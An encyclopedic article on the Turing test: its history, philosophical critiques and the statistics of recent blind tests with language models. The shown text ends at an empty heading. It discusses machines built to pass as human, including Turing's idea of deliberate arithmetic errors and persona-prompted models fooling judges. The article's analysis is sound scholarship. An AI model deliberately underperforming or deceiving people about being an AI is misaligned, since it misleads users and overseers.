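# Blind Tests of Whether a Chatbot Is Human: The Turing Test and Its Measurement Problems

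## The imitation game and the parts of a blind test

In the Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with partners they cannot see, then decides which is human and which is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it as the "imitation game" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Contest organisers, psychologists and computer scientists have since run many versions, some with live conversation and others with finished transcripts or recorded voices. A newer, related format is the arena, a platform where people compare two unnamed chatbots side by side and vote for one.

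All of these tests are blind, meaning that the judge (Turing wrote "interrogator") does not know who or what produced the words. The judge must decide whether a hidden partner, called a witness, is human or machine. Turing also used the word "witness" in passing.

### Turing's game

In the first version of the game, all the players are human. A man and a woman sit in one room and the judge sits in another, knowing them only as X and Y. The judge can question either of them and at the end has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The answers arrive typewritten, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the judge cannot hear their voices. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If he is X and the judge asks X about hair, he might invent a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth,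 though insisting that she was the woman would not help, since the man could type the same thing.

Turing then has a machine take the man's part. In place of "Can machines think?", he asks whether the judge will be wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman.

Typing also keeps looks, voice and strength out of the contest, while leaving the judge free to raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer given to the sum, after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. The game therefore rewards a machine for answering as a person would, even when that means doing the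 task worse.

Turing had described a narrower version two years earlier, in a 1948 report called "Intelligent Machinery". In it, a chess player has to tell whether a hidden opponent is a person or a "paper machine", a set of rules that somebody works through by hand. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) treats this version as an important source for the later games. It is also the only version Turing had some experience of. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in *The Turing Test* (2024) that he called it an idealised form of an experiment he had actually done.

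### The 70% forecast

The most famous number in the 1950 paper is part of a forecast that Turing makes well after giving the rules, just before answering objections. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so the forecast could hold even if judges did comfortably better than chance.

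Turing's text suggests that he meant these figures as a prediction, though many people have read them as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges for five minutes. He presented the sentence as a conjecture, and near the end of the paper he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for it would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. A pass mark would not need that kind of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also treats the percentage, the duration and the number of exchanges as adjustable in the test, although Turing fixed some of them in his forecast. Most commentators think the forecast had failed by 2000, but that failure does not count against the test.

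The paper offers the comparison with the man and the woman as a standard. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's writings, argued in his 2004 introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the opening game is part of the scoring, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) follows him. On this reading, the judge's error rate with the two human players is the level a machine has to reach. Experimenters have to run the human game too to measure that level, which may be one reason they have mostly set their pass marks in other ways.

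In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, the historian Bernardo Gonçalves (2024) doubts that the 30% was a measurement target. Two sentences after the forecast, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction, and Gonçalves takes the percentage as Turing's rough, round-number way of expressing that cultural change. This is a plausible account of Turing's motives, but it is harder to reconcile with his statement that satisfactory support for the forecast would have to come from doing the experiment. Gonçalves, however, reads that experiment too as a symbol of the change Turing expected.

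### The jury of 1952

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion that also included the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In it, Turing replaced the single judge with a jury. Each juror questions one hidden witness at a time and must do this "quite a number of times", and sometimes the witness is a man. The machine passes if a considerable proportion of the jury believes it is a man.

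Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, in IEEE Spectrum, describes a test in which jurors could ask anything and the machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more human. Turing thought a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred. His earlier forecast of fifty years, made in 1950, was for a much easier test, in which an average judge has five minutes and still gets it right seven times in ten.

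Turing also wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) concedes that this makes the machine's task somewhat easier. It explains the choice by saying that Turing was provoking people who felt certain of human superiority, and that an ordinary person's failure to spot the machine would serve that purpose well.

The change from two witnesses to one lets a juror say "machine" every time, whereas a judge who compares a man and a machine side by side has to call one of them human. Proudfoot reports that Turing worried jurors would do this, without proper consideration, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Psychologists call a lean towards one answer, whatever the evidence, response bias. Mixing in real men is a partial remedy, because a juror who always says "machine" will be wrong about every one of them.

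### A woman or a person?

Read literally, the 1950 paper describes a game in which the machine takes the man's part and tries to pass for a woman. Some scholars, including Susan Sterrett and Saul Traiger, have taken this reading seriously. In this version the machine's rival is a real woman, though in another variant the rival is a man who is also pretending to be a woman.

Copeland counters by pointing to a later page of the same paper, where the machine plays A and a man plays B. In the 1952 broadcast Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man, and in a 1951 talk he spoke of imitating a brain, without mentioning sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the case for the ungendered reading very strong, but notes Sterrett's dissent.

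Gonçalves thinks the search for one correct version is a mistake. He counts four pairings in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. In his view, Turing varied the players on purpose, as a physicist varies the conditions in a thought experiment. The text does favour a machine that imitates a person, at least in the passage where Turing comes closest to describing a test that could be run, and organisers of practical tests have generally built on that passage. But the literal reading has the advantage that the judge compares two performances. The man and the machine both pretend to be a woman, so neither can win just by behaving naturally.

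### What an experimenter has to decide

Proudfoot wrote in 2024 that no reported test had met Turing's specifications. She also noted that Turing set no duration or number of games, and that scholars still argue about the scoring. Anyone running a test has to decide these things, and each decision can change the result.

The result of a blind test depends on both the judges and the human witnesses. A judge who has spent years with chatbots will ask different questions from a student earning course credit, and some recent studies use a machine judge, an AI model that picks which partner is human. Judges are more likely to mistake a witness for a machine if the witness is tired, terse or writing in a second language than if the witness is a chatty native speaker. Experimenters therefore want a human baseline, the rate at which judges call real people human under the same conditions.

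The result also depends on what participants know and what incentives they have. Turing's human witness was supposed to help the judge. A volunteer without that instruction may joke, give one-word answers or pretend to be a bot, all of which help the machine pass. Paying judges a bonus for correct verdicts and human witnesses a bonus for convincing the judge gives the judges a reason to probe and the witnesses a reason to try. Judges also need to know that a machine may be present, since they have no reason to look for one if they don't suspect it.

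The channel determines which clues reach the judge. Text removes the voice but keeps the timing, so a judge can identify a machine that returns three flawless paragraphs in one second unless the software delays the reply. Speech also carries accent, breath and hesitation. The time for each witness depends on the length of the game and the number of witnesses. In a five-minute game with two witnesses, the judge has about two and a half minutes for each, enough for a few short exchanges.

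Most machines in recent tests are language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. A language model writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The text it starts from is the prompt, which normally contains the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. A persona prompt gives the model a human character and manner of writing to adopt, such as a nineteen-year-old who types in lower case and hates long answers.

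It is unclear whether Turing would have allowed such coaching. Gonçalves cites a lecture from about 1951 in which Turing called it a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's experiences to produce an intended result, and concludes that a specially prepared machine is not a valid player. Yet the deliberate arithmetic mistakes Turing described in 1950 and the tricks he permitted in 1952 look a lot like preparation. Turing noticed some of this tension himself. When he wrote that a learning machine would pick up human fallibility without coaching, he asked the reader to reconcile this with his earlier pages.

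Some blind tests still include the program ELIZA alongside language models. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1966. ELIZA uses hand-written rules to find a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it, swap the pronouns and put what remains into a template, so that "I am worried about my brother" can come back as "How long have you been worried about your brother?" When it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on". In its best-known script it plays a psychotherapist, a role in which turning every remark back into a question seems normal.

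People confided in ELIZA even though it holds no information about brothers or worry. The tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of such replies is now called the ELIZA effect. Some critics take it as proof that the Turing test is too easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that charming an ordinary user is different from withstanding questions from someone who knows that one of the two partners is a machine. That is right, but each experiment has to check whether its judges question hard enough for the difference to matter. Experimenters therefore include ELIZA as a manipulation check, a deliberately weak machine used to show that judges can detect a difference when there is one. If judges call ELIZA human about as often as they call the newest model human, the newest model's high score means very little.

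### One exchange in four designs

The last decision is the form of the verdict. In an invented example, a judge asks two respondents, "What's the worst thing about where you live?" A language model with a persona prompt replies, "the bins. they come tuesdays except when they dont". A person who types carefully replies, "Probably the traffic, although the park nearby makes up for it."

In a two-party test, the judge talks to only one witness, for example the model. The judge can question it about what happened last Tuesday, and then answers "human" or "machine". If the answer is "human", the experimenter still needs to know how often the same judges gave that answer for real people, including the careful typist.

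In a three-party test, the judge can question two witnesses, one human and one machine, and must name one as the human. If the judge picks the machine, the machine wins and the human is judged to be a machine. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which judges pick it as the human, which would be 50% if they guessed at random. A clever prompt can raise this rate, but so can a dull human witness.

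In a transcript test, the reader sees only the finished exchange and cannot ask questions, such as one about last Tuesday. The reader therefore relies more on style cues such as the missing apostrophe and the lower case, which in this example suggest the wrong answer.

In an arena, a second chatbot might have written the line about traffic, so there would be no human witness to find. The person comparing the replies, whom researchers usually call a rater, sees them without names and votes, in most arenas for the better one. A chatbot's win rate in an arena is the share of votes it wins, which is not the same measure as the win rate in a three-party test.

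"Which is human?" has a correct answer that the experimenter knows, so every verdict is right or wrong. "Which seems more human?" measures human-likeness, the degree to which a witness matches what raters expect of a person. The answer is an impression, and when both witnesses are chatbots, no answer is correct. "Which is better?" measures preference. A rater may reasonably find the bins reply more human but vote for the traffic reply because it is more polite. Whether the winner of any of these votes thinks is a separate question.

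In Turing's addition example, suppose one reply is 105721, given at once, and the other is 105621, given after half a minute. A rater who wants the better answer should choose the first, which is fast and correct, but a judge looking for the human has some reason to choose the second.

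## Arguments about what a verdict of "human" shows

Turing held that if a judge can question a machine about anything she likes and still takes it for a person, she has the same grounds for believing it thinks as she would have for believing a stranger does. Some critics reply that a mindless machine could pass this test, and others that a thinking machine might never pass it. The two objections are consistent, because the first concerns what a pass proves and the second concerns what a failure proves.

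### Turing's appeal to consistency

Turing made his case in answer to Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later joined him in the 1952 broadcast. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that this standard, taken strictly, rules out other people too, because the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, people instead adopt what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

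Besides appealing to politeness, which is not evidence, Turing compared his test to an oral examination, or viva voce, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. He imagined an examiner asking a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants that comparison. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each answer has to fit the last question, so a memorised poem would be no help. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering this way "an easy contrivance".

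The argument is that we credit other people with thought because of how they talk and act, since we can't observe their thoughts, so it would be a double standard to refuse the same credit to a machine that held up equally well under questioning. Turing claimed only that the question about the game could be answered without solving the mystery of consciousness. He also did not treat failure as proof of anything. He called it a very strong objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He replied that this need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well.

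Most of the later debate is about whether the grounds really are the same.

### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block strengthened the argument before attacking it. Because judges can be fooled, he removed them from the argument by supposing that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge's taste. He then considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, and described a machine that would have this capacity but no intelligence.

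The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour, a sentence each in turn, is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. A team of programmers could, in principle, list them all and store in a machine those in which the second party's contributions make sense. To give the machine a convincing character, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

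This machine would pass the viva on the sonnet, since the programmers would have foreseen every question in it. But it only matches strings, and if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it to a man who looks like a chess genius until we learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other.

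Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. That processing need not be human-like. He allowed that Martians with quite different inner workings could be intelligent, as could a machine built with the ability to learn and solve problems.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block himself estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's test takes about a hundred sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that this does not matter, because the view he was attacking is about what intelligence is, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. A defender might amend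 the definition, so that intelligence becomes the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponentially growing search. Block pointed out that this accepts his conclusion, because it puts a condition on internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to him, disputes even the conceptual point and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

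Block's argument works well against a definition but is weaker against a judge who treats conversation as evidence, because the size of the machine matters to her. Suppose the programmers store just one reply to each thing the judge might say, and she asks only four questions. By Block's figures, they still need about 10^60 entries for the fourth reply, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. So if a machine that fits in a building answers freely chosen questions well, it must be working out at least some of its answers. Block anticipated this reply and pointed out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a hybrid with a modest store of conversations and tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most of them. Whether the judge can rule out such a hybrid depends on how far she strays from the questions its builders expected.

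John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes an English speaker who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules and passes out answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either, however well it converses. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, which Harnad summarises as the view that the mind is a computer program, the brain is irrelevant and the Turing test is decisive. The best-known reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and would still not understand. Another objection is that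 we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour too. Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to them, not how we know they have it.

### Is the test too easy?

The philosopher Keith Gunderson made an early version of this charge in *The Imitation Game* (1964). He described a game in which a judge puts a foot through an opening in a wall and has to tell whether a man or a woman on the other side has stepped on it. If the man is replaced with a box that drops a rock whenever a foot appears, the judge may do no better than before, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate people. Gunderson was concerned less with gullible judges than with how little success in one game shows about the many other things that thinking covers. Turing can answer that a conversation, unlike a stamp on the foot, can turn to almost any subject, but this answer works only if the judge uses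 that freedom.

How easily a chatbot fools someone depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines. Block recalled that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the chatbot he had written. Block thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on such facts about the judge.

The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford saw judges' credulity as a symptom of bad experimental design. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), they noted that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing, and that a machine passes the Turing test when the judge detects no difference. A pass could mean that the machine is as good as a person or that the judge failed to ask the right questions, and the rules do not settle which. Settling it would require knowing which questions would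 reveal a difference, and therefore having a criterion of intelligence, which Turing had hoped to do without.

Their example comes from the game with a man and a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, distinguishing crimson from scarlet where a man would usually say red. A well-read judge would listen for this, so a successful male player would have to know about it too. Because later research might find another difference, the game has no stable endpoint.

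Hayes and Ford also thought the test rewards the wrong talent. A machine in a three-party test has to hide any inhuman abilities, watch the impression it makes and convince the judge that its human rival is the machine. They called the result "an artificial con artist". This is a good reason not to make passing the goal of a research field, which was their main concern, but a weaker reason to dismiss a pass. Deceiving an alert questioner on any subject she chooses seems to take considerable intelligence, unless the deceiver is something like Block's machine.

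They also object that half of all humans would fail, since the judge must call one of the two players a machine. That is true only if the machine is as convincing as a person. If the machine is unconvincing, a competent judge would identify nearly every human correctly.

A manipulation check only partly fixes the design flaw, because a judge who can recognize ELIZA as a machine may still miss a subtler difference. Hayes and Ford can always ask what would have happened if she had looked harder.

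### Is the test too hard?

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepted Turing's claim that anything that passes the test must be intelligent. Turing also claimed that people could build a machine that passes, but French denied that a machine could pass without having lived as people do.

He illustrated the point with a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they settle on a test. They will watch a real seagull and an inventor's machine on radar screens, and certify the machine as a flyer if they can never tell which is which. Anything that passes must be flying, but helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would all fail because the test only detects flight like a Nordic seagull's.

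French thought that a judge could expose any machine without a human past by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people form unconsciously. In one of his examples, the judge asks for a rating from 0 to 10 of how plausible "Flugly" is as the name of a child's teddy bear, a bank accountant in a W. C. Fields film and a glamorous film star. Before the test, the judge asks a sample of ordinary people fifty to a hundred such questions and averages their answers. She then asks both witnesses the same questions during the test and decides that the one whose ratings are closer to the averages is the human.

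English speakers find "Flugly" a rather sweet name for a teddy bear but a hopeless one for a film star. It sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", and in a nursery the "ugly" in it recalls the Ugly Duckling. Programmers cannot prepare a list of such words, because no dictionary contains them and the judge can invent as many as she likes. French argued that organisers could not draw a line if they tried to ban such questions as unfair, because "rate purses as weapons" uses everyday words and relies on the same network of associations. Keeping only questions like "What is the capital of France?" would leave out analogy and categorisation, which any test of intelligence ought to cover. Answers also depend on the body, because someone with eyes on their knees would have different associations with crawling, cycling and long trousers. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, repeated that a rigorous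 typed test could reveal physical differences between the witnesses.

Peter Turney, a computer scientist, agreed that the test is too strong but thought French was wrong about the questions. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), he used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. For the film star, he counted the pages that contained "glamorous" and had a capitalised word starting with "Flu" near "actress", then divided by the number of pages containing both "actress" and "glamorous". He did the equivalent for the accountant and the bear, then rescaled the three results to run from 1 to 10. He fixed the method before running any searches. The star scored 1, the accountant 2 and the bear 10.

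French had ranked the three uses in the same order, although he thought "Flugly" was a good name for the accountant. The data were flimsy, since the only hit for the actress was a page about milk advertisements, where the "Flu" word was "Fluid". Turney's numbers have held up less well than his underlying idea that people with bodies leave statistical traces of their associations in the text they write, and that a machine without a body can detect them. Language models use such traces on a far larger scale.

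*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported that judges chose one persona-prompted model over the real person 73% of the time. Anyone who holds both of French's views can either accept that the model is intelligent or say that these judges, who had no polled ratings to compare, were not rigorous enough. The second answer makes the test depend on the judge's skill, which is what Hayes and Ford complained of.

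### Proudfoot on the observer's part

Block asked whether a machine's thinking could depend on how gullible people are. On Diane Proudfoot's reading of Turing, the answer is a qualified yes. Turing wrote in his 1948 report that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our state of mind and training as on the thing's properties. Proudfoot takes him to treat intelligence as a response-dependent property, as some philosophers treat colour. On their view, a lemon is yellow if it looks yellow to people with normal sight in daylight. Similarly, on her reading, a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted imitation game.

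Unlike ELIZA's users, a judge in the three-party imitation game is looking for a machine and has a real person to compare it with. If she tends to see a mind behind any friendly sentence, she will do so for both witnesses, which gives the machine no advantage.

This protects against credulity that the judge applies evenly. It cannot correct a judge's false idea of what machines are like, which also affects the verdict. The "average" judge, unlike daylight, also changes from one decade to the next, because people who use chatbots every day learn how chatbots tend to respond. On Proudfoot's reading, an unchanged machine might therefore stop being intelligent as its judges gained experience. Turing seems to have been willing to accept something close to this. In the 1948 report he wrote that one man might consider an object intelligent and another might not, because the second had found out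 the rules of its behaviour.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) favours the response-dependent view, which gives the observer a role, but agrees with Hayes and Ford in rejecting the test, partly because a pass may only show that the questioner was not clever enough.

### The dispute over language models

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the three-party experiments) argued in *Nature* that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and treats passing a Turing test as part of the evidence for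 it. Erika Johnson lists three levels in her description of the argument for the University of California. The lowest, "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second covers expert feats such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four researchers judged that leading models had reached the first two levels, and noted that few humans reach the third.

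Their argument is Turing's appeal to consistency, with more evidence. They reject the premise that we must look inside a machine before crediting it with intelligence, since we don't do this with other people. They also reject the idea that intelligence needs a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a reader, Daniel Story, pointed out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it human-centred bias when critics count tasks that involve movement.

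In the same discussion the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the premise that equal behaviour is equal evidence. He began with a giant look-up table like Block's, but his better argument doesn't need it. When a person answers well, we know that a human brain produced the answers, and we have some idea from our own case of what that involves. When a machine answers well, we know that engineers built it, so we have to consider other explanations. Maudlin wrote that a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance until she learns that people have been making convincing imitations, and then she is right to want more evidence. This seems the most serious reply to Turing, because it explains why the grounds might differ without claiming that only humans can think. Maudlin went further and said that output alone could never be enough.

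Research on how models work internally should help settle worries about how their answers arise. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cited studies of models learning new patterns from the text they are given, and thought it implausible to explain this as mere interpolation between training examples. But the contributor was less confident than Chen and colleagues, and wanted to know more about how bodies, emotions and lived experience contribute to learning.

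Other doubts are about the test itself. In *The Turing test is not a good benchmark for thought in LLMs* (2023), the philosophers Tim Bayne and Iwan Williams reject the premise that passing is a good measure of thought in large language models (LLMs). Because these models learn from human writing, human-like conversation is weaker evidence of thought in them than it would be in a machine that had never seen such writing.

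In *The Turing Test and our shifting conceptions of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the premise that fluent conversation shows general intelligence. A machine that could only play chess beat the world champion, although people had thought that chess required general intelligence. Mitchell thinks that conversation may not require it either, and points to evidence that fluency can be separate from other kinds of thinking in humans too.

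Chen and colleagues could accept most of Mitchell's argument without weakening their own much, since conversation is only their lowest level and they rely more on the expert feats. Maudlin's objection is a bigger problem for them because it applies to an olympiad medal as much as to small talk.

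## How verdicts become a pass or a fail

People often can't agree on whether a machine has passed, because the same percentage means different things in different test designs. Suppose judges take a machine for a person 54% of the time. If each judge met one witness, the figure means little until we know how often the same judges judged real people to be human. If each judge chose between the machine and a person, 54% means that judges picked the machine as the human slightly more often than they picked the person.

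### Sensitivity and response bias in a two-party test

The 54% comes from an experiment reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). About 400 judges each held one typed conversation of up to five minutes. They called the language model GPT-4 human 54% of the time, its predecessor GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

Psychologists analyse such figures with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from her tendency to favour one answer. The theory assumes that every witness gives the judge an impression of humanness that falls on a scale. Impressions of people form a bell curve, and impressions of the machine form another of the same width, usually lower on the scale. The judge says "human" when an impression lies above her threshold. Her sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime",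 is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Her response bias, written c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between those centres.

Both can be worked out from two percentages. Let H be the share of real people whom judges call human and F the share of machines they call human. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas in their usual form:

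d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For GPT-4, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.54) is 0.10, so d' is 0.34 and c is −0.27. The negative c means judges set their threshold below the midpoint and so leaned towards "human". A d' of 0.34 is small, since an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would be right only about 57% of the time if people and machines were equally common. For ELIZA, d' is 1.21. With GPT-4 still judged human 54% of the time, its d' would have been zero if judges had called only 54% of real people human, and 1.18 if they had called 90% of them human.

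This scale can also measure progress, which Hayes and Ford complained an imitation game could not do because it can register only complete success. The d' value fell from 1.21 for ELIZA to 0.34 for GPT-4.

The title of the 2024 paper rests on the finding that GPT-4's 54% was not significantly different from 50%. Comparing it with the 67% for real people is a better test of whether judges could tell the two apart. The paper reports that difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.017, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if judges treated both kinds of witness alike. A simple comparison of the two percentages, with about 100 games behind each, gives weaker evidence, with a p-value of around 0.05 and a 95% interval for d' from roughly 0 to 0.7. The judges could probably tell GPT-4 from a person slightly better than chance, but the experiment was too small to determine how much better.

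### What judges believe about the odds

Response bias is sometimes justified. A judge who has good reason to think nine partners in ten are people should say "human" unless she sees strong evidence against it. But if she is wrong about the proportions, her verdicts shift for reasons unrelated to the machine.

Judges with a d' of 1 who set their threshold to be right as often as possible would call a machine human 31% of the time if they believed that half the witnesses were machines. That rate would fall to 5% if they believed that three quarters were machines, and rise to 73% if they believed that only a quarter were. The rate at which they call real people human would move in the same direction, from 69% down to 27% or up to 95%, so an experimenter who has measured this human baseline can spot the shift.

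Something like this may have happened in the 2024 study. Jones and Bergen told judges that they would meet either a human or an AI, but three of the four kinds of witness were machines, and each kind appeared about equally often. Judges said "human" in about 48% of all games, nearly twice the true share of people. This is consistent with judges assuming even odds, although the exit survey did not ask what they had assumed. If they had known the real proportions, they would probably have said "machine" more often, lowering the scores of both GPT-4 and the human witnesses.

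People who get no warning that an AI may be present lean further towards "human". In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in online work groups without telling the other members. Participants later identified 32% of the agents as AI and mistook 28% of the people for AI, which gives a d' of about 0.12. The researchers call the lean towards "human" slight, but they measured it with β, which is always close to 1 when sensitivity is close to zero, however strong the lean. Measured with c, the lean is about 0.54, or 0.37 without the "not sure" answers. Both figures exceed the 0.27 of the 2024 study.

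Language models acting as judges also misuse such information. An ideal judge who learns what share of the texts is machine-written adjusts her odds by exactly as much as that share implies. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told models what share of a set of German texts was AI-written. Models with only their initial training adjusted too little, and most of those further trained as assistants adjusted too much.

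### Why 50% means chance in a three-party test

In a three-party test, the judge knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and must label exactly one of them "human". A general tendency to answer "human", or a wrong belief about the share of machines, therefore cannot help the machine. If the judge guesses, the machine is judged human 50% of the time. In a two-party test, a judge who guesses "human" 80% of the time will judge both machines and real people to be human at that rate.

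Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, accepts 50% as the threshold only for the three-party test and treats the human baseline as the general criterion. In a two-party test, the verdicts on people and machines are independent, so both could be judged human 90% of the time.

Judges who must choose can still favour the left-hand panel or the first answer, so experimenters vary the positions. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges one human and one AI answer to the same question, with every pair in both orders. Human judges had no measurable preference for either position, but GPT-4, acting as a judge, strongly favoured the first. The instruction also affected how well people told the answers apart. When GPT-5 wrote the AI answers, people asked to find the AI answer had a d' of 0.77, while people asked to find the human one had a d' of only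 0.27, even though finding either answer identifies the other.

Signal detection theory also predicts how a result from a two-party test should carry over to a game with two witnesses. A judge with a d' of 0.34 who assesses each witness as well as she would assess one alone should find the human in about 60% of games, giving the machine a win rate of about 40%. GPT-4's 54% in the two-party test and a 40% win rate in the two-witness game could therefore come from the same machine and the same judges. The judge may do worse than predicted, because she has to split her time between two conversations.

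*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports tests of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both designs. When the model was prompted to pose as a person, judges correctly identified it in 18 of 41 single chats (44%) and in 22 of 31 games with two chats side by side (71%). The side-by-side version also lasted five minutes instead of two, included a quiz on the instructions and paid a bonus for correct answers, so the presence of a human for comparison may explain only part of the increase. The single-chat version had no human witnesses, so its results can't show whether the 44% reflects poor sensitivity or a tendency to answer "human".

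### Three pass marks

In an earlier online study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen compared their results with three pass marks: fooling 30% of judges, fooling 50%, and being judged human as often as real people were. Some versions of GPT-4 met the first mark, and Jones and Bergen left open whether GPT-4 could pass the test.

The 30% mark comes from Turing's 1950 forecast. A blog post, *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), suggests that ELIZA fulfilled the forecast about thirty-five years early. In a three-party test, 30% has a fixed meaning, which Giunti expresses as a share of the optimal 50%. In a two-party test, its meaning depends on how often judges call people human. If they call 95% of people human, a machine that scores 30% is easy to spot, but if they call only 30% of people human, the same score makes the machine indistinguishable from a person.

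In 2024, Jones and Bergen defended the 50% mark by arguing that it shows whether judges can identify machines better than chance. That is a sensible question about online deception, but in a two-party test the answer depends on how suspicious the judges are.

The human baseline takes account of judges' suspicion, but a machine could reach it without improving. Jones and Bergen suggest that real people scored only 67% because judges had come to think more highly of AI. If that opinion keeps rising, judges will mistake more people for machines, and the baseline will fall.

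The table applies the three marks to results from the two-party study and from Jones and Bergen's 2026 three-party study, which tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the three-party rows, reaching 50% is the same as equalling the human rivals.

| Witness | Test | Score | 30% | 50% | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | Two-party | 22% | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| GPT-4 | Two-party | 54% | Met | Met | Missed (people scored 67%) |
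| LLaMa with persona prompt, student judges | Three-party | 45% | Met | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt, all judges | Three-party | 73% | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |

### When judges find no difference

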